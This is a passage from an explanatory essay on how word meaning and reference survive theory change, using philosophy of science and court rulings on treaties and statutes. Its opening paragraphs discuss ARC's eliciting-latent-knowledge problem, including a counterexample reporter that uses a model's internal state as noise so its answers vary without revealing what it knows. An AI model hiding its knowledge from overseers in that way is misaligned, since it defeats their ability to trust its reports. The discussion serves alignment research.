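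If A's developer trains the new version to reproduce the old verdicts on "high-risk", the result can also be either a simulator of the old A or a translator. For the old payment to a front company that the police exposed only later, a simulator would answer "not high-risk", while a translator would apply the old concept to what the new version knows and answer "high-risk". Anchor cases can't distinguish the two if the old A was well informed about all of them.

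In the vault example, a simulator counts as a failure. An agreement might call for either a simulator or a translator, depending on whether the parties promised the old A's verdicts or the standard behind them. The old verdicts are much easier to deliver because a pinned model supplies them directly, but only a translator can apply the old standard with new knowledge.

Finding the translator has proved hard even in thought experiments. ARC's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers should depend on details that a simulator ignores. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider consistent with the video, so its answers vary without revealing what the AI knows.

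For value-laden terms, it is also unclear where the missing information would come from. *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks how a finite set of human answers to purely factual questions could teach a system about values. One reader replied that the information would come from assuming that a true boundary exists for the system to find. If A and B never settled whether "harmful" covers a humiliating joke, that assumption may be false, and no amount of training on the cases they did settle would supply the answer.

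## Does a word keep its reference when the theory behind it is replaced?

A promise covers the things its words refer to. If a word can lose or change its reference when people replace the theory behind it, the promise may come to cover different things or nothing.

Suppose that in 1500 a monastery accepts land from a patron and promises in return to record the position of every planet once a week. People then counted seven planets. *planet / dwarf planet*, an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, quotes the English monk Ælfric, who in 992 listed them as the sun, the moon and five stars that move on paths of their own. His list did not include the earth. By 1790 astronomers had accepted Copernicus's view that the earth and the other planets circle the sun, and William Herschel had discovered Uranus. Which bodies should the patron's heirs expect to find in the records that year? Philosophers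 disagree about such cases mainly because they disagree about how a word gets its reference.

### When a theory defines its own words

On the descriptive view, a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. For a scientific term, the theory supplies the description. David Lewis made this idea precise in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. His method is to write the theory as one long sentence, replace each new term with a variable, and look for the things that make the sentence true. Many 18th-century chemists held that phlogiston is a substance that all burning bodies release. Their theory becomes "all burning bodies release x". No substance fits, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Lewis was willing, though, to let a term refer to something that nearly fits.

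Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), drew a radical conclusion from the link between theory and meaning:

1. The principles of a theory help to fix the meanings of its terms.
2. A better theory usually contradicts some of those principles.
3. Scientists who adopt the better theory give up the contradicted principles.
4. They therefore give up the old meanings too, even if they keep the words.

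He called two concepts incommensurable when nobody can define the old one in the new vocabulary or connect the two by a true law. His most detailed example is impetus. Some medieval thinkers held that a thrown stone keeps moving because the hand has put an inner force into it. A 2 kg stone moving at 3 metres per second has an impetus of 6 and, in Newton's mechanics, a momentum of 6. But impetus causes the motion, whereas momentum results from it. Force is a cause in Newton's theory, but by his second law the force needed to keep the stone moving steadily through empty space is zero. So nothing in Newton's theory has both the value of impetus and its causal role.

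Thomas Kuhn published a similar argument in the same year, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton 2010) quotes the main passages. Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's at low speeds, but Kuhn argued that the derived laws only resemble Newton's, because they are about Einstein's mass, which, unlike Newton's, can turn into energy. He also defended the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves: "Part of what they meant by 'earth' was fixed position."

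*Meta-Incommensurability* points out that incommensurable concepts can still be compared. The diagonal of a square is visibly longer than its side, even though the two have no common unit.

What the monastery owes on the descriptive view depends on which medieval beliefs about planets belong to the description.

| What makes something a planet | Bodies the records should cover in 1790 |
|---|---|
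| It moves against the fixed stars | Sun, Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus, comets, the moons of Jupiter and Saturn |
| It circles the earth | Moon |
| It is on the medieval list | Sun, Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn |
| All of these | Moon |

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in them. He argues that this imprecision is usually harmless because every reasonable choice gives the same referent. It is not harmless for "planet", because adding the belief that there are exactly seven planets to the definition would leave the word referring to nothing.

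The heirs might try to judge the records by medieval standards. Feyerabend allowed that one person can use concepts from two frameworks on different occasions, but not in the same argument. The heirs would then have to ignore any evidence that presupposes a moving earth. Kuhn at first advised people on opposite sides of a scientific revolution to become translators, but he later argued that an exact translation often does not exist.

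Feyerabend's example of "up" and "down" illustrates a problem for the descriptive view. People once used these words for a fixed direction in space, which is why they thought that anyone on the far side of a round earth would fall off. If that belief was part of the meaning, someone who promised to let a bucket down a well had promised to move it in a direction that doesn't exist. Yet anyone at the well could see whether the bucket had gone down. Ordinary promises seem to depend less on the truth of the theory behind their words than the descriptive view implies.

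### Naming a kind from a sample

Saul Kripke proposed in lectures in 1970 that a name gets its reference from an initial act of naming. On his account, later speakers inherit the reference by picking up the name from earlier ones, even if much of what they believe about the thing named is false. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), gave a similar account of words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "gold".

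Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a complicated chemical formula that he shortened to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Putnam argued that one was still referring to H₂O and the other to XYZ, so what was in their heads did not determine what they referred to.

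His explanation is that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" applies the word to anything that is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a long time. A speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, and chemistry later corrected that mistake without changing the word's reference.

If a merchant on Earth had promised in 1750 to deliver water and delivered XYZ, he would have broken his promise, although it would have taken scientists about fifty years to find out. Putnam also thought speakers can rely on experts. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could. Someone who promises to plant an elm and plants a beech has broken the promise, whatever he pictured when he made it.

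This is a direct reply to Kuhn and Feyerabend. Raatikainen explains that two theories that refer to the same thing can be compared even if the meaning of the word has changed. The reply is less decisive than it looks, because Kuhn endorsed parts of the causal theory in several later essays, as McDowell (2025) observes in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*.

The causal view has a strange result for the monastery. Five of the seven medieval planets are large bodies that circle the sun. If "planet" referred to whatever kind most of the examples belonged to, then the sun and the moon were never planets and the earth always was. The monks would have been breaking their promise from the first week by not recording the earth's position, which neither party could have wanted.

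Putnam's account may avoid this problem. Naming by example assumes that the sample is the same kind of thing as most of what people call by that word. If a speaker mistakenly points to a glass of gin and says "this is water", the assumption is false and other conditions determine what the word covers. But it is hard to say whether five planets out of seven are enough to satisfy the assumption. The causal view also leaves out why the parties wanted the thing. Someone who ordered water to wash a floor would have been satisfied with XYZ.

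### The qua problem

Every sample belongs to many kinds. In Norton's example, someone who says "cat" while pointing at a furry animal might be naming cats, furry things, four-legged things or all living things. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is what the speaker named the sample as. A speaker can narrow the choice by adding a description such as "this animal", but then the reference depends partly on the description, and the difficulties of the descriptive view return.

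Heavy water is a real example. Its molecules contain a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron, and chemists first isolated it in 1933. It looks like ordinary water, and every lake contains a little, but it freezes at almost 4 °C and kills animals if it replaces enough of the water in their bodies. When people in 1750 used the word "water", they may have named the compound of hydrogen and oxygen in all its forms, or only the common form, and the original act of pointing doesn't settle which. If a supplier had promised a ship's crew water and filled the tanks with heavy water, he could argue on the first reading that he had kept his promise.

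Norton suggests looking at how close together the possible referents are. Suppose a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 49 or 52 grams. The weight is slightly off, but the bag must contain ten coins because it can't contain 9.8. Norton calls such a space of referents sparse, and in a sparse space a word can keep its referent despite errors in the theory. Copernicus and his opponents disagreed about whether the earth moves, but they were talking about the same earth because there was no other candidate nearby. In a dense space, even a small change in the theory changes the referent. For example, the functions y = x and y = sin x are different, though they are almost the same near zero.

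Norton associates sparse spaces with realism about science and dense ones with antirealism, and so doesn't expect the dispute to end. Parties to a promise can ask whether one particular word has a close rival without settling that dispute. Norton thinks Twin Earth baffles people who know some chemistry because modern chemistry leaves no room for a liquid like XYZ. That is fair for XYZ as Putnam described it, but heavy water is close enough to ordinary water to cause trouble in a contract.

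### One word, two masses

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that some words have more than one referent and no fact determines which one speakers meant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main example is "mass" as Newtonians used it, which he said partially refers to proper mass and partially refers to relativistic mass. Proper mass is the same at any speed. Relativistic mass is the proper mass multiplied by

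γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. On Field's account, a Newtonian sentence about mass is true if it comes out true for both quantities, false if it comes out false for both, and otherwise neither.

| Newtonian statement | With proper mass | With relativistic mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
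| A body's mass is the same at any speed | True | False | Neither |
| Both of the above | False | False | False |
| Of two bodies at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum | True | True | True |

This explains how Newton could have been partly right without meaning exactly one of the two quantities. The same applies to promises. Suppose a Newtonian promised to launch a probe with a mass under 4.5 kg, and the probe has a proper mass of 4 kg and travels at 60% of the speed of light. At that speed γ is 1.25, so its relativistic mass is 5 kg. On Field's account the promise is neither kept nor broken, and he offers no rule for who should then pay.

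At ordinary speeds, it hardly matters whether Newton's "mass" refers to relativistic mass or proper mass. For a one-tonne satellite in low orbit, the relativistic mass is greater by only about a third of a milligram. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes judging whether a term in physics refers by whether its referent can be specified within the range where the theory is accurate. An agreement about freight would be well within that range for Newton's theory.

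Norton thinks "mass" kept its reference, and loosely describes mass as the property that measures a body's resistance to acceleration. At high speeds, more than one quantity fits that description. A probe with a proper mass of 4 kg moving at 60% of the speed of light resists a sideways push as if it had a mass of 5 kg, and a push along its path as if it had a mass of about 7.8 kg. Field seems right that "mass" could have referred to any of several closely related quantities, even though nobody could have noticed this in Newton's time.

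### Priestley's air

In the 1770s Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He believed that burning bodies release phlogiston and that air stops supporting a flame when it can absorb no more. He therefore concluded that the gas was air with its phlogiston removed, and called it "dephlogisticated air". The gas was mostly what chemists now call oxygen.

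On the strict descriptive view, "dephlogisticated air" never referred to anything, since phlogiston doesn't exist. On a simple causal view, it always referred to oxygen. Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that it sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to nothing, depending on what led Priestley to use the phrase on a given occasion. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described breathing the gas he had collected and feeling unusually well, but to nothing when he used the phrase for whatever remains after air loses its phlogiston. Kitcher called the range of ways a community can fix a term's reference the term's "reference potential". He held that a concept changes when its reference potential changes, and in 1982 he applied this account to the history of the word "gene".

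Suppose an apothecary in 1775 promised a patient a bottle of dephlogisticated air, the gas Priestley had breathed. He could keep the promise by delivering oxygen. If he instead promised to remove all the phlogiston from the air in the patient's bedroom, nothing he did could keep that promise. Most people would probably judge the two cases this way, and neither of the simpler views gives both results.

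Kitcher's method works less well for two people than for one, because it is based on what led a particular speaker to use the word, and a promise has both a speaker and a hearer. The apothecary may have had the gas in Priestley's bottle in mind while the patient was thinking of the theory. The reference then depends on whose use counts, which the method doesn't decide.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

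All these views assume that something in past use settles what a word covers, or at least narrows it to a few candidates. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann doubted this in 1945. He argued that words for physical things have an "open texture", meaning that no definition can cover every situation that might arise. His examples, listed in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, include a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears, and gold that gives off radiation. He concluded, "There will always remain a margin of uncertainty."

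Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people are often unsure whether to call a colour pink. "Gold" has open texture: jewellers rarely disagree about what is gold, and doubt arises only if something new turns up. If a jeweller promised a gold ring and delivered one made of a metal that passed every known test for gold but gave off an unknown radiation, Waismann's view would be that the word's past use doesn't settle whether the promise was kept. The parties would have to decide, and their decision would add to the agreement.

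*Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries, and that he doesn't clearly separate what a word means from what people can find out. The first objection suggests that the jewellery trade's habits might settle the case without a definition. The second suggests that the doubt could be about the metal rather than the word. Physicists have made radioactive forms of gold, and they call them gold because their atoms also have 79 protons.

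They may have discovered that the word already covered these forms, or they may have extended it. A story Mark Wilson published in 1982 illustrates how hard it is to tell which. On an island where only birds fly, people who have never met outsiders see an aeroplane fly over and land, and they call it a bird. If they had first found it wrecked in the forest, they would have said it wasn't a bird. In either case, they would think they were using the word as they always had.

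Suppose an islander had promised a neighbour every bird that came down on his land, and the aeroplane lands there. Whether he owes it to the neighbour seems to depend on how the islanders first came across aeroplanes. The causal view doesn't help, because every bird they had named was both a flying thing and an animal of a certain kind. On Waismann's view, the promise didn't settle the matter.

Temporal externalists hold that later usage can help determine what people meant earlier. On this view, if the community comes to call aeroplanes "birds", an earlier promise about birds covered them from the start. Jackman, in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, argues that people already talk this way, since they attribute more continuity to past words than past use could support. Jackman prefers to count future use as well rather than conclude that meaning doesn't depend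 on use at all.

This is a problem for promises, because the islander could not have known what he was promising, however carefully he thought, and afterwards he would have a reason to persuade his neighbours that aeroplanes aren't birds. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* reduces this problem by counting only changes that people make because they think they have learned something, and excluding those they make for practical reasons. This restriction would support the UK Supreme Court's decision about the bank's covenant if accountants began to include unrealised gains in profit to make accounts more useful, rather than because they had discovered what profit is.

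The distinction is harder to apply to "mass". Most physicists now use the word for proper mass alone. If they do so because this better describes what mass is, Newton meant proper mass all along, and the promise about the probe was kept. If they do so because it makes the equations easier to use, Field's conclusion still holds.

### Staying on the same topic

Conceptual engineers, who study how to improve concepts as well as describe them, face a similar objection. In 1963 P. F. Strawson complained that replacing an ordinary concept with a more exact one changes the subject. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who wishes he understood the human heart.

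Herman Cappelen replied in *Fixing Language* (2018) that a topic can stay the same even when a word's extension changes, because topics are less finely divided than extensions. This is plausible for planets. Medieval monks and modern astronomers can disagree about how many planets there are, which they couldn't do if they were discussing different things, and people kept discussing planets after the 2006 definition excluded Pluto. But a shared topic settles very little about what a promise requires. The monks and the heirs may both be talking about planets while the monks think they owe records of seven bodies, including the sun and the moon, and the heirs think they should have records of the earth and Uranus instead of those two.

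Also in 2018, Michael Prinzing suggested that a revised concept continues the old one if it does the same job. This test can settle what a promise requires when continuity of topic cannot. If the patron wanted the records for casting horoscopes, the old list of seven would do, and a record of the earth's position would be useless. The test would also explain why someone who lets a bucket down a well keeps a promise made under a false theory of "down".

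But the parties to a promise may want different things from it. The patron might have wanted horoscopes, while the monks might have kept the records mainly to check the date of Easter, which depends on the sun and the moon. Records without the other five planets would still serve the monks' purpose, but not the patron's.

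## How do international courts read treaty words whose meaning has moved?

A judge has to decide which party wins even when it is unclear whether a word still refers to the same thing. International judges often face this problem because treaties can stay in force for generations and no legislature can update their wording. They start from what the parties intended when they made the treaty, which favours the meaning the words had then. But they sometimes hold that the parties intended a word's meaning to change over time, and then they apply its present meaning. Lawyers call this evolutive interpretation.

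### An act and the right it created

In the 1920s the United States and the Netherlands both claimed Palmas, a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States had taken over Spain's rights in the region through an 1898 treaty, and argued that Spain had owned the island because Spanish explorers discovered it in the 16th century. The Netherlands based its claim on having long exercised authority there. The arbitrator, Max Huber, decided the dispute in 1928 in the *Island of Palmas Case*.

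Both sides agreed that an act's legal effect depends on the law at the time of the act. Huber therefore judged the discovery by the law of the early 1500s, and assumed for the sake of argument that seeing an island was then enough to own it. But he added that a right lasts only if it meets the conditions that the law later develops. By the 19th century a state had to occupy territory effectively, and there was no sign that Spain had ever governed Palmas. Spain therefore had no valid title to pass on in 1898, and Huber awarded the island to the Netherlands.

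Lawyers call these two principles the intertemporal rule. The first would apply easily to A's promise, since the law at signing would decide whether A and B had made a valid agreement. The second is harder to apply to a promise. Ownership of territory binds every state, so other states have an interest in whether the owner still governs it, whereas a promise concerns only its parties. Long agreements would also be insecure if every right under them had to qualify again whenever the law changed.

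Under an early draft of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code of treaty law, treaties were to be read in the light of the law in force when they were signed. The drafters later dropped the reference to signing because they thought the right date depended on what the parties had intended.

### "Sacred trust", "territorial status" and sea turtles

After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern the former German colony of South West Africa, now Namibia. The League's Covenant of 1919 described the well-being and development of the peoples of such territories as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa later argued that the negotiators had seen this type of mandate as little different from annexation.

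The International Court of Justice (ICJ, 1971), the main court of the United Nations, rejected this argument in an advisory opinion. It accepted that a court must follow the parties' intentions at the time of the treaty, but held that the Covenant's concepts were "by definition evolutionary" and that the parties must be deemed to have accepted this. By 1971 the UN Charter and a 1960 declaration on colonial independence had changed the law, and 13 of the 15 other mandated territories had left international supervision. The ICJ concluded that the trust's ultimate aim was self-determination and independence. The text gives this reading some support, because the Covenant referred to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", a condition that would end.

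In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), Greece asked the ICJ to hear its dispute with Turkey over the seabed, relying on a 1928 treaty for settling disputes. When it joined that treaty, Greece had excluded disputes about its "territorial status". It argued that the exclusion could not cover the continental shelf, which was not a legal concept at the time. The ICJ replied that "territorial status" was a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration, and presumed that its meaning was intended to change with the law. The exclusion therefore covered the shelf, and the ICJ could not hear the case. Greece's position was also inconsistent, because it needed the word "rights" in the 1928 treaty to cover new rights over the seabed while insisting that its own exclusion keep its original meaning.

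The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) reasoned similarly in *US–Shrimp* (1998). The United States had banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles, and defended the ban under a 1947 exception for conserving "exhaustible natural resources". Some exporting countries argued that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals, since animals reproduce. The Appellate Body held that living species can be exhausted too, and that it should read words written fifty years earlier in light of present environmental concerns. The United States still lost, because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way.

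The evidence of intention was better here than in the Greek case. WTO members had carried the 1947 wording into a new 1994 agreement whose preamble referred to sustainable development. The meaning of "exhaustible" had also probably not changed, since people in 1947 knew that hunting could wipe out a species.

In a 2009 WTO case about Chinese restrictions on publications and audiovisual products, the disputed words were "sound recording distribution services". China had opened these services to foreign firms when it joined the WTO in 2001, and said it had meant only physical products such as CDs. The Appellate Body held that the words also covered online distribution. It called them sufficiently generic for their application to change over time, and noted that WTO commitments run indefinitely. It added that if words kept their meaning from the date of each commitment, two countries could use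 the same phrase and have different obligations.

### Tourists on the San Juan River

The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica owns about 140 kilometres of its southern bank. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation on that stretch "con objetos de comercio". In the 1990s Nicaragua began charging passengers on Costa Rican boats, and the two countries disagreed about whether the right covered carrying tourists. The ICJ (2009) had to interpret both "objetos" and "comercio".

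Nicaragua translated the phrase as "with articles of trade", which would limit the right to boats carrying goods. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". The Spanish word "objetos" can mean either articles or purposes, but the ICJ adopted Costa Rica's translation because the sentence continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica". Commerce with Nicaragua makes sense, but "articles of trade with Nicaragua" hardly does. Both countries had also written "for the purposes of commerce" in English translations they submitted to an arbitrator in 1887.

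Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "comercio" meant buying and selling goods. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers on the river at a good profit, but said that nobody then called this commerce. Costa Rica cited a 19th-century dictionary that also defined the word as dealings between peoples, which would cover visits between villages and trips by public officials. The ICJ rejected this reading because it would allow nearly all navigation and leave the phrase with no purpose.

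It rejected Nicaragua's reading by the following argument:

1. A court must follow the common intention that the parties had when they made the treaty.
2. They may have intended a word to have a meaning that could change.
3. If they used a generic term, they must have known that its meaning was likely to change.
4. If the treaty also runs for a very long time or indefinitely, a court should presume, as a general rule, that they intended the term to change with it.
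5. "Comercio" is generic because it refers to a class of activity, and the treaty created a perpetual right.

The word therefore has the meaning it bears each time someone applies the treaty. The ICJ didn't decide whether the meaning had changed since 1858. It held that carrying people is commercial today if they, or others on their behalf, pay more than a token price. The right covers tourist boats but not police boats or free public services. The judges agreed unanimously that it includes carrying passengers and tourists.

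### Two judges who reached the same result differently

In *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2009), the judge objected that neither country had produced evidence that they intended the meaning of "comercio" to change. An 1852 dictionary defined it mainly as buying, selling or exchanging things, and Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted a right that would expand to its own disadvantage. Skotnikov added that two countries can agree on a permanent right whose content is fixed, so neither the generic word nor the treaty's duration settled the question.

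Skotnikov nevertheless accepted that the treaty covered tourist boats, because of how the two countries had behaved. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists for at least a decade. Nicaragua had regulated the boats without protesting, although it repeatedly objected to Costa Rican police boats. In 1994 the two tourism ministers had also signed an understanding about tourism in the area.

Guillaume (2009), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, took a third approach. (A judge ad hoc joins the ICJ for a single case.) He agreed that the aim was to find the joint intention of 1858, and that judges need presumptions because treaties rarely state whether the meaning of their words may change. But he pointed to presumptions against such change. Parties to a treaty are presumably influenced by the law they know rather than by future law, and a court should not presume that a state has limited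 its sovereignty over its own territory. He still thought the word had probably covered passengers from the start, because in the mid-19th century boatmen on the San Juan had carried paying emigrants travelling from the east coast of the United States to California.

All three routes lead to the same result, so the case does little to show which is correct. If there had been no paying passengers in 1858 and Nicaragua had protested against the first tourist boat, only the ICJ's presumption would have given Costa Rica the right.

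### Which words are generic?

Critics often say that courts apply the label "generic" inconsistently. Guillaume sorted earlier decisions by whether the judges had used the original meaning or a changing one. The table shows some of these decisions, along with the San Juan case.

| Disputed words | Text | Decision | Meaning applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dispute" | Treaties between the United States and Morocco, 1787 and 1836 | ICJ, 1952 | Original |
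| "Centre of the main channel" | Anglo-German treaty, 1890 | ICJ, 1999 | Original |
| "Sacred trust" | League of Nations Covenant, 1919 | ICJ, 1971 | Changing |
| "Territorial status" | Greek exclusion from a 1928 treaty | ICJ, 1978 | Changing |
| "Comercio" | Treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, 1858 | ICJ, 2009 | Changing |

A fixed meaning for the river channel is easy to justify, since a border should not move whenever geographers revise their vocabulary. It is harder to explain why the ICJ gave "dispute" the meaning it had in 1787 and 1836, since the word seems as general as "territorial status".

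The definitions of "generic" also differ. In the Greek case the ICJ meant a term covering every matter that falls under a legal concept, and in the San Juan case it meant a word for a class of activity. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011) quotes Judge Higgins, who in 1999 described a generic term as a known legal term whose content the parties expected to change. The San Juan definition excludes very little, since most common nouns refer to a class of something. Higgins's definition is narrower, but a judge has to know what the parties expected before applying it, so calling a term generic in her sense can't be evidence of what they expected.

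Another criticism is that evolutive interpretation suits vague words but not ambiguous ones. "Comercio" is vague because its boundary is uncertain, and later practice can help to draw it. "Objetos" is ambiguous because it has two separate meanings, and the parties presumably had one of them in mind. If modern Spanish dropped one of those meanings, that would be no reason to think the drafters had meant the other. The ICJ's method was consistent with this distinction, as it used grammar and 19th-century documents to interpret "objetos" and present meaning to interpret "comercio". "High-risk" is vague like "comercio". But if A had promised to report every suspicious "account", which could mean a bank account or a customer's written explanation, later usage wouldn't show which one A had meant.

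Milanovic (2009), in *The ICJ and Evolutionary Treaty Interpretation*, argues that the ICJ confused a word's meaning with its application. "Cruel" has long meant causing pain or suffering, but people now apply it to punishments they once accepted, such as public hanging. He thinks a court should keep the original meaning and let its application change. If courts instead followed changes in meaning, and "commerce" came to mean only sexual intercourse, a sense some dictionaries already list, Costa Rica's right would cover nothing else. Milanovic would therefore allow tourist boats if "comercio" meant any exchange for profit in 1858, but not if it meant only trade in goods.

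Recent advisory opinions on climate change fit this distinction. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea defines marine pollution as people introducing substances or energy into the sea with harmful effects. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that greenhouse gas emissions meet this definition, and the ICJ agreed in its climate opinion of July 2025. Neither court needed to claim that the word "pollution" had changed meaning.

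The distinction works less well when a treaty doesn't define its terms. The 1858 treaty doesn't define "comercio", which could plausibly have meant either "exchange for profit" or "trade in goods". Milanovic suggests that people may have applied a broad meaning only to goods because nothing else was traded. That doesn't fit the San Juan, where boats were already carrying paying passengers. Skotnikov and Guillaume disagreed about whether people in 1858 would have called that business commerce.

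### How parties can update a word together

The Vienna Convention tells judges to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) adds three things that they must take into account:

- any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret the treaty;
- any later practice in applying it that establishes their agreement about its meaning;
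- any relevant rules of international law that apply between them.

The first two let the parties update a term without amending the treaty. Skotnikov's argument about the tourist boats relied on later practice. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, quotes the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, as saying that later practice may narrow or widen the range of possible interpretations, and that it carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. But the Commission presumes that the parties are interpreting their treaty, not amending it. Binder also notes that the rule helps only with changes that involve all the parties.

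Nicaragua could see the tourist boats and regulated them, so its failure to protest was good evidence that it accepted them. The Restatement's rule on course of performance is similar, so B's silence would support A's new reading only if B knew the reading had changed.

A party cannot decide alone to do something close to what it promised. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube together. After Hungary abandoned the work, Slovakia defended damming the river on its own territory as an "approximate application" of the treaty. The ICJ rejected this defence in 1997. Binder thinks the court was right, because nobody had said how close an approximation must be or who would judge it. A would face the same objection if it argued that 30 of the 50 original transactions were close enough.

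The evolutive cases don't help A either. In each, the ICJ or the Appellate Body looked to general usage or developments in the law, and neither body treated one party's private change of mind as a change in a word's meaning. If the whole trade came to read "high-risk" as A's new version does, A could argue that the term is generic. A would also need a long-term agreement, since the ICJ's presumption doesn't cover short contracts.

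### Finding an intention or assigning one

The ICJ says it applies a treaty term's present meaning out of respect for what the parties intended, which is plausible if there is evidence that they expected that meaning to change. Guillaume describes a 1989 arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal about a maritime boundary that France and Portugal had agreed in 1960. The tribunal found that states already knew in 1959 that the limit of the continental shelf could move outward, so the boundary followed the later, wider shelf. It refused to extend the boundary to exclusive economic zones, which did not exist in 1960.

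In the San Juan case, the ICJ inferred from the treaty's generic wording and its duration that the two countries intended the meaning to change over time. *The Effect of the Passage of Time on the Interpretation of Treaties* (2011) asks whether this takes full account of what they intended. The weak step is the assumption that anyone who uses a generic term must know its meaning is likely to change, but people use general words every day without thinking about how their successors will use them.

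Bjorge (2014), in *The Means of Interpretation Admissible for the Establishment of the Intention*, defends the ICJ by redefining the parties' intention as whatever a court finds when it applies the rules of interpretation correctly. A common intention belongs to two states together, so a court has to establish it from objective factors such as the text, its purpose and later conduct. Bjorge admits that his definition is nearly circular, but keeps it because the International Law Commission has produced nothing better. Under it, a presumption that is one of the rules can't misrepresent what the parties intended.

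Bjorge also relies on Ronald Dworkin's example of a congressman who votes for "equal protection" of fundamental interests but doesn't think education is one. His abstract intention is to protect whatever is fundamental, while his concrete intention leaves out education. Both descriptions are true, so a judge who thinks education is fundamental can't use history to decide which intention to follow. Bjorge assumes that the abstract intention matters more. That assumption is persuasive for human rights, since people who promise to respect them presumably want to protect the right things even if their own list is mistaken. It is less persuasive for a bargain, because the concrete list may be what the parties negotiated and made concessions to get.

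The monastery promised to record the position of every planet. "Planet" is a general term and the promise had no end date, so under the ICJ's presumption the patron's heirs would be entitled to records of the earth and Uranus in 1790, even if the patron had wanted the old seven planets for horoscopes. A court could avoid that result by giving more weight to the agreement's purpose, which the Vienna Convention also requires it to consider.

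The ICJ seems to have assigned an intention to the parties to the 1858 treaty. There was no evidence that either country had considered whether the meaning of "comercio" might change, and Nicaragua had good reason not to want it to. The presumption is more likely to match what states intend in treaties signed since 2009, because their lawyers can now expect a court to update an undefined general word in a permanent treaty, and can define the word if they want its meaning fixed.

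## How do national courts read old words in statutes, constitutions and contracts?

A national legislature can amend a statute when its wording becomes outdated, whereas nobody can reword a treaty on behalf of the states that signed it. That gives national judges a reason to keep a word's old meaning and leave changes to lawmakers, as the U.S. Supreme Court has mostly done in recent years. Judges elsewhere, and some on the same court, reply that lawmakers rarely make those changes. Legislatures don't generally update private contracts, and American courts have had to decide whether old licences cover new technology.

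### The case for the original meaning

Dominic Oliveira drove trucks under an agreement that called him an independent contractor and required arbitration of all disputes. When he sued over his pay, the company invoked the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses but exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. That phrase suggests only employees to a modern lawyer, but in 1925 it usually meant any agreement to perform work. In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the 1925 meaning, so Oliveira's case could stay in court.

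Lawyers call this the original public meaning, the sense that ordinary readers would have given the words when the legislature adopted them. It may differ from what the legislators privately expected. The court gave two main reasons for following it:

- Democratic authority: the Constitution sets a demanding procedure for passing laws, and judges who gave old words new meanings would be amending statutes without it.
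- Reliance: people would find themselves under different rules from those in force when the legislature passed the statute.

The democratic argument is strong here because nobody voted to narrow the exemption. The meaning of "employment" narrowed over the 20th century, partly under the influence of the newer word "employee". If the law had followed that change, many drivers would have lost access to the courts. Updating old words can take rights away as well as extend them, although people who want judges to do it usually choose examples in which the modern meaning is more generous.

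A related argument is that a fixed text gives people notice of the law. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018, reprinted by FindLaw), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that there would be no point in writing laws down if their meaning could shift with each new judge. That is a good objection to judges changing the meaning at will, but a weaker one to judges following changes in ordinary usage. Someone who read the 1925 act in 2015 would probably have understood "employment" in its modern sense. The original meaning gives good notice to people who were alive when the law passed and to anyone who can consult old dictionaries.

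### The case for reading old words in the present

William Eskridge, an American law professor, set out the main alternative for statutes in a 1987 article and a 1994 book, both called *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*. He argued that a judge should consider the text, the history of its adoption, and how society and the law have changed since. A clear, recent text should usually settle the case, but the older the statute and the more conditions have changed, the more weight a judge should give to present conditions.

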